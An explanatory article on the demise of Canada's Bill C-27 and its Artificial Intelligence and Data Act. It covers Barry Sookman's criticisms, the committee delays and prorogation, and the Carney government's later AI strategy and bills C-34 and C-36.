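# Barry Sookman on the end of Bill C-27 and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

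## What Bill C-27 proposed and how it ended

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a Canadian federal bill that would have replaced the country's privacy law for businesses and given Canada its first general law on artificial intelligence, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced it in June 2022. The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when the governor general prorogued Parliament on Trudeau's advice. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and terminates government bills that have not become law.

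Barry Sookman, senior counsel at the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, was one of AIDA's most persistent critics. He practises technology law and wrote the treatise *Computer, Internet and Electronic Commerce Law*. He looked back at the bill most fully on 1 June 2026, when he testified to a House of Commons committee in a personal capacity.

### The three acts

Two of the bill's three acts dealt with privacy. As Charland, Savoie and van den Berg (2022) explain in *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, the Library of Parliament's guide to the bill, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the privacy rules in a statute from 2000 and toughened the penalties for breaking them. The Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal Act would have set up a tribunal to hear appeals from the federal Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose the penalties the commissioner recommended. Only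 the third act, AIDA, was new. The government had tried to pass the other two in Bill C-11 of November 2020, which died when Parliament dissolved for an election in August 2021.

### How AIDA would have worked

AIDA would have covered AI systems in international and interprovincial trade. A business that designed or developed a system, or made it available, would have had to assess whether it was a "high-impact system", the category that carried the main duties. If it was, the business had to set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, and monitor whether those measures worked. It had to keep records of its reasoning and notify the minister if use of the system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Anyone who supplied or operated a high-impact system also had to publish a plain-language description of its purpose, its output and the steps they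 had taken against its risks.

"Harm" meant physical or psychological injury to a person, damage to their property, or financial loss. "Biased output" meant output that treated someone adversely and without justification on a ground of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act. Neither definition covered harm to a group or to society unless particular people were also harmed.

The bill did not list high-impact systems or give a test for recognising one. It left the criteria to delegated regulation, meaning binding rules that the executive makes under powers in an act, without a new vote in Parliament. A company reading the bill in 2022 could therefore see what duties came with a high-impact system, but could not tell whether it had one. Cabinet would also have defined "material harm" and designed a scheme of administrative penalties by regulation, and it would have chosen the date on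 which AIDA came into force.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry that drafted AIDA, would also have administered it, and the minister would have enforced it. According to Charland and her co-authors, the minister could demand a company's records, and could order an audit at the company's expense if there were reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the rules. The minister could then order the company to address the audit's findings. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using or supplying it, and could file that order in the Federal Court to give it the force of a court order.

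The bill also provided for an AI and Data Commissioner, a post that would have been less independent than it sounds. The minister could choose whether to designate a senior official as commissioner and which powers to delegate, but could not delegate the power to make regulations.

A company that broke the main duties would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its gross global revenue, whichever was greater. AIDA would also have created separate offences for more serious conduct. One was possessing personal information for use in an AI system, knowing that someone had obtained it through an offence. Another was releasing a system that then caused serious harm, knowing that such harm was likely or being reckless about the risk. The maximum fine for these offences would have been $25 million or 5% of revenue, and an individual could have gone to prison for up to five years less a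 day.

AIDA would not have applied to federal institutions, or to any product, service or activity under the control of the defence minister or the heads of Canada's two main intelligence agencies. Cabinet could have exempted more departments and agencies by regulation.

### The minister's amendments of 2023

The government began to revise AIDA while the House of Commons industry committee was studying it. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, told the committee on 26 September 2023, its first day on the bill, that he was considering changes to both the privacy act and AIDA. Two days later the committee demanded the drafts. Champagne sent an outline on 3 October, but members still did not have the full wording when they met on 17 October. IT World Canada's *Opposition still demands full wording of planned federal privacy, AI laws* reports that the Liberal chair, Joël Lightbound,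 had to break a tie to keep the hearings going.

The AIDA text arrived on 28 November. In the accompanying letter, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) wrote that the most consistent request from stakeholders and parliamentarians had been for more clarity. The amendments answered it with a schedule of seven classes of use that would count as high-impact:

- decisions about employment, such as hiring, pay and dismissal;
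- decisions about whether a person gets a service, at what price and with what priority;
- the processing of biometric information to identify people or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
- the moderation and ranking of content on online platforms;
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices, which already had their own regulations;
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the parties before them;
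- policing.

Cabinet could have added, changed or removed classes by regulation. The amendments also dealt with general-purpose systems, meaning systems designed for many uses, including some their developers had not foreseen. ChatGPT had appeared five months after the bill was introduced. Before releasing a general-purpose system, a developer would have had to assess the foreseeable adverse impacts, test its safeguards and have a third party assess its compliance. It would also have had to make best efforts to let the public recognise the system's output as AI-generated.

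The revised text would have given the commissioner statutory powers to enter premises, test systems and conduct audits. But the commissioner would have remained part of ISED, and the minister would have kept the power to order remedies. The act still would not have covered the government's own use of AI, although it would have applied to commercial systems sold to police or courts.

None of this entered the bill. The committee never reached the clause containing AIDA, so the act's text was unchanged from June 2022 when the bill lapsed in January 2025.

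### The path through the House

The House began debating the bill's general principle, at second reading, on 4 November 2022. On 24 April 2023 it approved the bill in two votes, 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, and sent it to the industry committee. These dates come from the Parliament of Canada's official record, *C-27*. *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), a chronology by the law firm Gowling WLG on Mondaq, instead gives April 2022 as the start of second reading, two months before the bill was introduced.

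Five months passed before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology took up the bill. It held 21 meetings between 26 September 2023 and 14 February 2024, mostly to hear witnesses. The committee's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that clause-by-clause review, in which members vote on each amendment and each clause, began on 8 April 2024.

The committee took the clauses in order, which put AIDA near the end. Clause 2 contained the entire new privacy act, and AIDA was clause 39 of 40. Lightbound said that clause 2 alone had 156 amendments, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. By Gowling's count, the committee had considered 11 amendments by November 2024.

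The committee paused its review at the end of May 2024 and returned to the bill in September. On 23 September, members agreed to spend the next few weeks on other work and resume the bill on 21 October, according to that day's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024). They met on it once more before the break, on 26 September, and were still on clause 2, according to the committee's *Evidence Number 136* (2024). Rick Perkins, a Conservative, explained his party's amendment to move the tribunal's powers to the Privacy Commissioner. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party (NDP) suggested waiting for the government's revised position, and Perkins turned to a motion about subsidies for electric vehicles. By the transcript's time stamps, the exchange on the bill's text took less than five minutes.

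The committee did not resume on 21 October, and the official record lists no later meeting on the bill. In November members confirmed that the pause would last until at least February 2025.

### How prorogation ended the bill

The governor general exercises the Crown's power to prorogue Parliament on the prime minister's advice. On 6 January 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Governor General Mary Simon issued the order published in the Canada Gazette as *Proclamation Proroguing Parliament to March 24, 2025* (2025).

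The end of the session automatically ended all proceedings before Parliament. Committees ceased to exist, and the House's instructions to them to study particular bills (orders of reference) lapsed. Government bills that have not received Royal Assent (the Crown's formal approval and the last step in making a law) are "entirely terminated" when a session ends, according to *The Parliamentary Cycle*, a chapter of the House of Commons of Canada's procedural manual. Private members' bills carry over to the next session, but C-27 did not because it was a government bill.

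The House could have reinstated Bill C-27 in a new session at the stage it had reached, either by unanimous consent or by adopting a motion after notice and debate. Otherwise, a minister would have had to introduce it again as a new bill. In *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025), the law firm Fasken considered reinstatement very unlikely in the political climate of that January. The House never voted on it. On 23 March 2025, the day before Parliament was due to return, the governor general dissolved it on the advice of Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, through the *Proclamation Dissolving Parliament* (2025), published in the Canada Gazette. Dissolution ends a Parliament and clears everything still before it. The general election was on 28 April 2025.

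Even if reinstated, the bill would have been far from passing. It would have returned to the committee at clause 2, with 38 more clauses to consider after that. It would then have gone through report stage, where the whole House considers the committee's version, and third reading. The Senate had not begun considering the bill. It would have held three readings and a committee study, and any Senate amendments would have gone back to the Commons.

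### Why the bill was still in committee

Prorogation was the immediate cause of the bill's end, but it does not explain why a bill introduced in June 2022 was still at clause 2 in January 2025.

Much of the delay came from the privacy half of the bill. The Conservatives opposed the tribunal as an added layer of bureaucracy, and Masse called it the major blocking point at the September meeting (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*). The committee worked through the bill in order, so the dispute over privacy enforcement kept it from ever debating amendments to AIDA.

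AIDA had its own problems. Fasken's lawyers point out that the government drafted it without prior consultation and left much of its substance to regulations, then had to redesign it while Parliament was considering it. Sookman made similar complaints. In November 2024 the opposition was still waiting for further changes. Perkins told the committee that the opposition parties had told Champagne clearly what they required on the tribunal and on AI, and that he had not come back with it. In the same transcript, the committee's *Evidence Number 146* (2024), Masse asked, "where the hell are the amendments from the government on Bill C-27?"

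In September, Champagne told reporters that the opposition parties had spent more than a year slowing the bill down. The remark annoyed the committee enough that its chair agreed to write to him. Masse said government members had themselves been delaying the bill. Ryan Turnbull, a Liberal member, rejected the word "filibuster" and described the long exchanges over the tribunal as honest disagreement.

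The committee also spent time on other business. Its meeting of 23 September was officially about Bill C-27, but the minutes record no work on any clause. After settling their schedule, members debated a motion for documents about Sustainable Development Technology Canada, a federal green technology fund that the Conservatives accused of conflicts of interest. A related dispute over the government's refusal to release unredacted documents about the fund paralysed the House that autumn (openparliament.ca, 2024). Even if Bill C-27 had left the committee in those months, it would have had trouble getting any further.

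Constantine Karbaliotis, a privacy lawyer at nNovation, told the privacy professionals' association IAPP in a January 2025 interview that delay in committee "to avoid giving the government a 'win'" had much more to do with the bill's failure than Trudeau's resignation, which he said was easy to blame. He held all the parties responsible because they had all promised at the previous election to update the privacy laws.

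The record supports Sookman on timing. The law required an election by 20 October 2025 in any case, and the Conservatives were expected to seek a vote of no confidence as early as 30 January. In September 2024, more than three months before the resignation, Masse doubted that the AI part could get through the Senate even if Parliament ran its full term. The resignation therefore probably made little difference to AIDA's chances of passing.

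Karbaliotis's account of motive is harder to confirm. The opposition may well have acted partly to deny the government a win, but it had also objected to the tribunal and to AIDA, and the minister had not produced the changes it said he had promised. The IAPP report also raises the possibility that members may have felt less need to hurry after January 2024, when the European Commission renewed its finding that Canadian law adequately protects Europeans' personal data.

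## What Sookman said was wrong with the bill

On 1 June 2026, the MP Ted Falk asked Barry Sookman which parts of Bill C-27 he had found most egregious. Sookman replied that the government had introduced the bill without consultation, that AIDA gave all regulatory authority to one ministry, and that it regulated the technology instead of its uses. He also called it an outline that left everything to regulation (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026).

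He had made versions of these complaints while the bill was pending, in a long blog post in January 2023, in testimony on 28 November 2023 and in a paper in June 2024. The minister's amendments to AIDA are dated the same day as the testimony, but Sookman had not seen them when he spoke, so only the 2024 paper deals with their full text.

### Consultation

In January 2023, Sookman wrote that the government had held "only very limited public consultations" before releasing AIDA. By 2026 he was saying it had held none. He complained that Canadians had not debated whether the country needed an AI law yet, or whether it should look like AIDA.

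Critics with very different aims from Sookman's also said that AIDA was drafted without prior consultation. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, made this point to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology in November 2023. She testified beside Sookman on behalf of the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), a charity that works for equality in law.

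Champagne had told the committee that ISED had held 300 meetings with interested parties. Civil society groups disputed this in December 2023, writing in OpenMedia's *AIDA Civil Society Letter to INDU HoC Committee* that the number appeared to be significantly smaller and that the list of participants was heavily weighted towards business. Champagne's letter on the amendments describes feedback received since the bill's introduction. Such feedback could improve the text, but it came too late to settle whether to have such a bill at all.

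### An outline for regulations to fill

In a January 2023 post, Sookman compared AIDA to a box of puzzle pieces with no picture on the lid, because the bill lacked criteria for high-impact systems and most of its duties began with the words "in accordance with the regulations".

The terms the bill did define were very broad. Its definition of an AI system included "partly autonomous" systems, which Sookman thought would cover basic cruise control. "Harm" had no minimum severity, so the risk of a robot vacuum cleaner breaking a flower pot could count. He gave these as examples of what the text allowed, not as predictions of what ISED would do. In other laws, Parliament has set a limit and still delegated the details. The Canada Consumer Product Safety Act, for example, gives its minister wide powers to make regulations, but it first defines a danger as an unreasonable hazard that could kill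 someone or damage their health.

Sookman accepted that the Supreme Court allows Parliament to delegate broadly, but he objected that people get much less say over a regulation than over a bill. They might have 60 days to comment on a draft regulation, whereas a bill goes through debate and committee study. He worried that the executive could settle contested questions, such as how to balance online safety against free expression, by declaring certain systems high-impact under AIDA. In *AIDA*, the published text of his opening remarks to the committee, Sookman (2023) called the bill "an affront to Parliamentary sovereignty".

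The government defended this design as a way to keep up with changing technology. That is a better reason to let cabinet update a list of regulated systems than to ask Parliament to pass an act without one. In 2023 the government proposed adding a list.

### One ministry

Under AIDA, ISED would have made policy, drafted the rules and enforced them. In his 2023 post, Sookman drew on Mardi Witzel, who had argued in an article for the Centre for International Governance Innovation that a regulator should be at arm's length from politics when its decisions affect particular interests. He conceded that Ottawa regulates food, drugs and consumer products in a somewhat similar way, but he thought those laws define their scope much more clearly and that AI would be in far more things.

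He also doubted that ISED had the expertise. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #99 for Industry, Science and Technology*, he told the committee that the Canadian Human Rights Commission should handle algorithmic discrimination because algorithms learn bias from data that people have already produced. But he noted in his own post that, among private companies, the Canadian Human Rights Act covers only federally regulated ones such as banks and airlines, and that its penalties are small. AIDA would have covered many more businesses, so moving the work to the commission would have left a gap unless Parliament and the provinces also changed their human rights laws.

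The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry acknowledged another concern, that ISED would regulate an industry it was also meant to promote. The 2023 amendments would have let the AI and Data Commissioner share information and make arrangements with other regulators, including OSFI, which supervises banks and insurers.

Sookman did not think this went far enough. The class on services would have included many decisions by banks and insurers. If ISED thought OSFI's rules were inadequate, AIDA would have let ISED write new ones, but Sookman thought it would be better to strengthen OSFI. He made the same argument about medical devices, but it is weaker there because the amendments left them out of the health care class, so cabinet would have had to change the schedule first.

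### The technology and its uses

The complaint that AIDA regulated a technology fits the original bill better than the proposed amendments, whose seven classes were all uses of AI, such as hiring or policing. The amendments never became part of the bill, and Sookman's answer in 2026 did not mention the proposed change.

Part of the complaint does apply to the amendments. Their duties for general-purpose systems would have applied regardless of how the systems were used. Sookman objected that these duties did not distinguish between systems that posed little risk and those that posed a great deal. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, reserves its heavier duties for general-purpose models that could pose "systemic" risks, initially those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

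He also objected that new duties on machine learning models, the trained components inside AI systems, could fall on individual researchers and open-source developers. But those duties applied only when someone supplied a model for use in a high-impact system.

### Why the amendments did not satisfy him

Sookman argued against the amendments in *Pulling the Plug on Federal AI Laws*, a 2024 paper from the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a think tank whose advisory council he sat on. But he called the new criteria for adding classes "a significant improvement", and he had told the committee in November that he was pleased to see courts and police investigations in the minister's outline.

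His main objection was that a system on the list counted as high-impact whether or not it was likely to hurt anyone. Before the full text came out, Sookman (2023) had already complained in *Government proposals to amend AIDA* that the government still would not say how much risk would make a system high-impact. Simply requiring harm would not have satisfied him either, because the definition of harm still had no minimum, and he thought even "hurt feelings" might count.

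#### The employment example

The first class in the schedule covered AI used in "matters relating to determinations in respect of employment", from recruitment to termination. Sookman wrote that this could include almost any AI tool an employer uses, such as tools for résumé screening, job matching and performance analysis.

Suppose a small company buys a tool that checks whether applicants for a driving job hold the right licence. Recruitment is one of the tool's intended uses, so it is a high-impact system, and nobody has to show that it has harmed or could harm an applicant. The supplier must assess the effects of its intended and foreseeable uses, take measures against harm and bias, and keep records. The company, which operates the tool, must make sure that the requirements on the supplier have been met, provide for human oversight and give users a way to report problems. Regulations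 would later determine how much work these duties involved.

The government's answer, in the guide attached to the minister's letter, cites a long history of discrimination in employment and evidence that AI can repeat it. The guide also says that a low-risk use would need "correspondingly minimal mitigation effort". On that reading, the licence checker would need little more than a short assessment and some records.

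Sookman replied that the guide had no legal force. He was right, but the amendments themselves offered small companies some protection, because they would have required each company to set up internal procedures proportionate to its size and risks. The company still could not know how the regulations would apply that principle to its licence checker.

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which Sookman described in his 2023 post, shows how a narrower rule can make an employer's duties clear. Employers there may use such a tool to screen candidates only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. They must also notify candidates who live in the city.

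Others had similar trouble with the class on services. A 1 March 2024 letter to the committee, catalogued as *Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024), listed the word "services" among concerns about the amendments.

#### Adding new classes

Before changing the list, cabinet would have had to consider the risk, severity and extent of adverse impacts, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already dealt with the use adequately. Sookman pointed out that cabinet had to consider these factors but was not bound by them, so it could add a use even if it found that another law already regulated it adequately. He also wanted cabinet to consider the effects on trade and innovation, which were not among the factors. None of the factors applied to the first seven classes.

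#### The commissioner, appeals and fines

Sookman wrote that the amendments did nothing to make the commissioner independent of ISED. That slightly overstates the problem, because the amendments added investigative powers to the post, but the commissioner would still have worked inside ISED.

He also objected that companies would have no right to appeal shutdown orders and administrative fines. In 2023 he had told the committee, more precisely, that the commissioner faced no "express" judicial oversight. The word "express" matters because Canadian courts can generally review federal officials' decisions even when an act doesn't provide for it. This review is usually narrower than a full appeal, so a company that thought the minister had misjudged the facts might have found it hard to win.

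The 2024 paper gives the maximum penalty as $25 million and 5% of global revenue, but that applied only to the most serious offences. For the main duties, the maximum was $10 million or 3%, the figures Sookman had given the committee. A company could also defend itself by showing that it had taken due care.

Even the lower figure was high by Canadian standards. In his 2023 post, Sookman compared it with the $5 million maximum under the consumer product and hazardous products laws. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million. He also warned that a company could be liable twice for the same conduct, because AIDA and the new privacy act both regulated how businesses anonymized data.

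### How an unfinished bill could slow business

Sookman also argued that AIDA did damage without becoming law, an argument that began as a prediction. Often one company trains an AI model, another builds an application on it, a consultant installs the application and a customer uses it. The original bill made anyone who designed, developed, supplied or managed a system responsible for it. But a company that rents out a model over the internet usually cannot see what its customers do with it. In January 2023, Sookman predicted that such companies would need contracts to get that information and to decide who would pay if something went wrong. He doubted that they could always agree on the terms.

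By 2026, Sookman was describing this from his experience negotiating hundreds of technology agreements, some of them while AIDA was pending. In *AI Regulation in Canada*, the written version of his testimony, he said that laws like AIDA, whether in force or only proposed, could make negotiations much longer and sometimes stop them (Sookman, 2026). The parties could not agree on who should bear the risk, what standards to meet, or which duties to pass on to subcontractors. Agreements with foreign companies were the hardest to reach.

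For example, a bank signing a five-year contract in 2023 had to allow for the possibility that AIDA would come into force before the contract ended. The bank and its supplier would each want the other to pay for compliance, but without regulations, neither could estimate the cost.

Sookman's claim about delayed deals rests on his own practice. He did not describe a particular contract to the committee or say how many deals were delayed, so it is unclear how often this happened. He mentioned AIDA alongside privacy law and OSFI's guidelines, which may have caused some of the delays. In 2023 he cited a survey in which half of the European AI start-ups questioned feared that the EU's act would slow innovation, but it covered only expectations about a different law.

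The minister's letter gives Sookman some indirect support. The minister reported that AI developers were worried about being held responsible for what happened after they handed a system over. This confirms that the concern was real, but not that it held up any contracts. The amendments tried to address it by giving separate duties to those who built models, those who supplied systems and those who operated them. Unlike Sookman, the minister saw the uncertainty as a reason to pass AIDA, and he warned that investors would stay away if Parliament failed to do so.

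AIDA may have delayed some contracts, but Sookman's own evidence indicates that it did not stop AI adoption from growing. He told the committee in 2026 that organisations in Canada, as elsewhere, had adopted AI at an increasing rate without a specific law, and AIDA was pending for a good part of that time.

### Critics who wanted a stronger law

Many of AIDA's critics thought it would do too little. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with Sookman that the bill lacked detail. In a passage he quotes in his 2023 post, she compared its enforcement scheme to a rough draft on a cocktail napkin.

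Sookman and Scassa disagreed about the bill's definition of harm. Scassa argued that because it covered only individuals, it missed the harm that biased AI does to whole groups. She also noted that the minister could stop the use of a system only if there was a risk of "harm", which did not include biased output. A discriminatory system might therefore have escaped such an order. Sookman suggested that these were perhaps "features rather than bugs". He wrote that product safety law also protects individuals, and that human rights bodies could already order remedies for discrimination.

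Thomasen wanted changes that would have made AIDA much broader. LEAF asked for the definition of harm to include harm to groups, and for the definition of bias to cover proxies, such as a postal code that stands in for race. Thomasen's example was an eating disorder clinic that replaced its front-line workers with a chatbot after they voted to unionise. The workers lost their jobs, others may have become more afraid to organise, and patients had to rely on a system not equipped to help them. A law that covered only harm to individuals would address only some of this.

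Sookman thought the high-impact category was too broad, while Thomasen thought it would exclude too much. She suggested removing the category so that regulations could set different duties for different systems, and told the committee that the cost of preventing harm should not deter it. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #99 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Sookman says that small companies lack the resources to work out complicated rules with lawyers, and that entrepreneurs might move to the United States.

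Another witness told the committee on 5 December 2023 that defining harm in individual terms left the law "effectively toothless", and agreed with Sookman that the commissioner was not independent (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, 2023). Sookman did not always want a narrower law. In January 2023 he criticised AIDA for leaving out the government's own use of AI, which he thought might be the most important use.

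Critics on both sides could therefore want the bill stopped. Balsillie, Clement and colleagues wrote in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, on behalf of academics and digital rights groups, that AIDA's flaws in process and substance were well documented. Fenwick McKelvey of Concordia University signed the recommendations "reluctantly" because of the committee's flawed process and the Assembly of First Nations' concerns about consultation. Sookman ended his 2024 paper by quoting Bianca Wylie and her co-author McDonald, who thought AIDA so weak that Parliament should stop it entirely. He agreed with them about the process, but much of his paper argues that AIDA would have been too burdensome.

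### Whether the faults ended the bill

The flaws Sookman described do not by themselves show why the bill died. Most of them were already in the text when the House approved it at second reading. The committee never voted on AIDA's clauses, so members never rejected it in a vote for being too vague, too strict or too weak.

The criticism helped produce the amendments, which gave the committee more to study. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce welcomed the government's efforts but wanted more opportunities for industry to comment on the new text. In November 2023, Brian Masse of the NDP asked Sookman what the committee should do once the rest of the amendments arrived. Sookman advised it to drop AIDA, study the subject and wait for a proper bill. He said this would lose no time, since the government expected to need two years to write the regulations anyway. The government kept AIDA in the bill.

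## What he expected next and what the new government did

Sookman said little in public about the end of Bill C-27 at the time. His known forecasts are a few remarks to the IAPP in January 2025:

- The new government would probably hold a consultation on regulating AI and base its approach partly on the results, because critics had attacked the last government for not holding one on AIDA.
- The G7, which Canada chaired in 2025, would concentrate on the adoption of AI.
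- A Conservative government would stay closer to American policy than the Liberals had, and might be reluctant to introduce a new AI bill right away.
- A Conservative-led Parliament might turn to narrower laws, on subjects such as deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) or transparency about AI models.

A Conservative win looked likely. On 5 January 2025, the polling site 338Canada projected between 208 and 255 seats for the party, with 172 needed for a majority.

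Sookman's blog lists two posts from 2025 under the tag *AI regulation*. One is about copyright, and the other reviews his most popular posts of the year. Neither discusses the bill's end; in the review, he notes only that Parliament did not pass AIDA. On 11 December 2024, less than a month before prorogation, he repeated his worry that AIDA would over-regulate and cited an article about OpenAI withholding its video generator Sora from the EU and the UK.

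### A Liberal government that dropped AIDA

Carney's Liberals won the April election and formed a minority government, so Sookman's predictions about the Conservatives could not be tested. But the Liberals did much of what he had expected the Conservatives to do.

Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In his first speech as minister, in June 2025, Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to Global News' *AI minister says focus is more on economic benefits, less on regulation*. He said that neither the United States nor China wanted to accept constraints, and that regulating alone would be a waste of time for Canada. He added that Bill C-27 was "not gone", but that the government had to re-examine it.

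Solomon was more definite on 23 June, when he said that the government would not bring AIDA back wholesale but might revive parts of it (Hemmadi, *Liberals won’t reintroduce old AI law but will address copyright issues*, 2025). By December he was planning to bring back the privacy half of C-27 without its "all-encompassing attempt to regulate AI", according to *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025), a Canadian Press report published by paNOW.

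Constantine Karbaliotis had come closer to this in the same IAPP article, where he predicted that if the Liberals stayed in power, they would probably reintroduce C-27 without AIDA and deal with AI in a separate law later.

The separate law has not appeared. On 15 June 2026 Gabriel Ste-Marie, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked Solomon whether he intended to introduce an AI bill like the third part of C-27. Solomon replied by citing the job and adoption targets in his new AI strategy. When Ste-Marie pressed him about oversight, Solomon pointed to two other bills, one on online safety and one on privacy. In the transcript from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, he neither promises an AI bill nor refuses to introduce one.

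It is less clear how closely the Liberals followed Washington. Solomon placed Canada between the EU, which he thought regulated too much, and the United States and China. In December 2025 he announced AI agreements with Germany, the UK and the EU. Heidi Tworek, who teaches history and public policy at the University of British Columbia, told the Canadian Press that the Trump administration's attitude made it harder to pass regulation. She also thought the government was more interested in innovation.

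There is no evidence that Sookman caused any of this. Solomon gave productivity and foreign competition as his reasons. Businesses in general had called AIDA vague and a threat to innovation, so he could have heard those complaints from many people. Sookman testified on 1 June 2026, only three days before the government published its strategy and a year after Solomon had ruled out reviving AIDA in full.

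### Adoption at the G7 and at home

Sookman's forecast about the G7 proved correct. At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Alberta, the leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that was mostly about helping governments and small businesses use AI. The mood had begun to change in February, a month after Sookman's remarks, when US Vice President JD Vance criticized AI regulation at a summit in Paris.

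Canada's policy moved in the same direction. Carney told his cabinet to deploy "AI at scale" to raise productivity, according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*. AI for All, the national strategy he and Solomon launched on 4 June 2026, aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from about 12% to 60% by 2034.

The strategy also has a part on protecting Canadians. Promislow, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, list its main commitments: new privacy and online safety laws, watermarks on AI-generated content, a certification programme for trusted AI, and $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Solomon told the committee that this money doubled the institute's budget. Raquel Dancho, a Conservative, said the $50 million was about 2% of the $2.3 billion the strategy committed, and complained that the strategy did not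 address cybersecurity separately.

### The consultations

Sookman was partly right about consultation. In June 2025 Solomon mocked the idea of going into "a little black box", consulting 5,000 people and coming out with a Canadian regulatory solution. He objected to Canada regulating alone as much as to consulting the public. Within two weeks he promised to consult before introducing new AI rules.

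That October the government held a public consultation on its AI strategy while a task force carried out what Solomon's department called a "30-day sprint". BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws* reports that some 6,500 people had filled in the online form by the time Solomon spoke in Montréal late that month. The government later counted more than 11,000 contributions. Sookman had said that people might get 60 days, twice as long, to comment on a single draft regulation under AIDA. Despite the short consultation, the strategy, which Solomon had expected to publish by January 2026, did not come out until June.

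Critics said the 28-member task force gave industry too much weight. The Trudeau government had faced the same complaint over Bill C-27. Andrew Clement, using public records, counted 216 businesses and industry groups that it had consulted about the bill and only nine civil society groups. In June 2026 Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative, asked Solomon how he had made sure the new strategy reflected Canadian views when Google, Amazon, IBM and Tesla had sent submissions. He answered that the government also listens to foreign companies that employ Canadians, and described the process as "consultation, not dictation".

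This consultation was about a strategy, and regulation was one subject among many. Sookman had expected the government to consult on how to regulate AI and then decide. A second consultation, on AI transparency, came closer to that. It closed on 22 September 2026, after the government had introduced its online safety and privacy bills, so it could inform amendments or a later law but not the original design of those bills.

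Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, proposed a separate act in his submission, *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026). He wanted AI companies to publish their safety policies, including when they would escalate a dangerous conversation. He also wanted them to disclose the works in their training data and report yearly on government demands for users' information.

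### The narrower laws

The government has introduced the kind of narrower legislation that Sookman thought the Conservatives might favour. It put four AI-related bills before Parliament in about six months, according to *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit* (Osman, 2026). One would ban the use of deepfakes in elections, and another would make it a crime to share sexualised deepfakes of people without their consent. There is still no law on model transparency, Sookman's other example of narrower legislation.

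#### Bill C-34

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would put a duty of care on large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. It would require them to have safety plans and would create a Digital Safety Commission to approve the plans and enforce the rules. Platforms would have to bar users under 16 until the commission approved their plans.

The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have procedures for users who talk about suicide, self-harm or violence, as The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more* (2026) explains. The government introduced the bill in June 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Solomon told the industry committee that OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's behaviour eight months earlier but nobody had escalated the case.

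C-34 leaves key decisions to be made after it passes, a weakness that Sookman had complained about in AIDA. Geist (2026), in *Regulator First, Rules Later*, counts roughly 50 such decisions, left to cabinet and to a commission that does not yet exist. When MPs asked Marc Miller, the minister responsible, what a platform would have to do to escape the ban on under-16s, he said the regulator would draw up the guidelines. One government MP defended the gaps by saying a bill that settled everything would run to 1,500 pages, a claim that Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, calls implausible.

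The bill names the services it is mainly about, which the original AIDA did not. A commission, rather than a ministry, would enforce the bill.

The House began second reading debate on 21 October 2026, and the bill was before the heritage committee by early November. Miller testified on 1 December, and *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026) described the hearing the next day. By 5 December, one day of public testimony remained and the committee was due to turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The Liberals now have a majority, so the opposition is less able to outvote the government in committee on C-34 than it was on C-27.

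#### Bill C-36

On 15 June 2026, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, which contains the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and would replace the privacy half of C-27. He told the committee that the bill would let people have their data deleted, treat children's data as sensitive, and require transparency when an algorithm makes a decision about someone's mortgage or job. Fines could reach $10 million or 3% of global revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*. AIDA had the same maximum fines for breaches of its main duties.

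The bill drops the tribunal that had held up C-27 in committee. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, a new commissioner would instead take over regulating privacy in business from the federal Privacy Commissioner. Solomon said the new commissioner would also enforce C-34.

C-36 has moved more slowly than C-34. In late July it was at second reading but had not yet been debated, according to the official record, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026). It was still pending when Parliament returned in September. If the House approves it in principle, the bill will go to the industry committee, where C-27 stalled.

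### What the new measures leave out

The new measures address AIDA's subject unevenly, going furthest on platforms and chatbots. C-34's safety plans would cover much the same ground as the class on online content in the 2023 amendments. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary asked the heritage committee to make this explicit by naming recommender systems and addictive design in the bill.

C-34 also imposes a duty to label synthetic content, which overlaps with AIDA's proposed rule that people should be able to recognise AI output. Geist thinks labelling does not fully solve the problem of content that can mislead.

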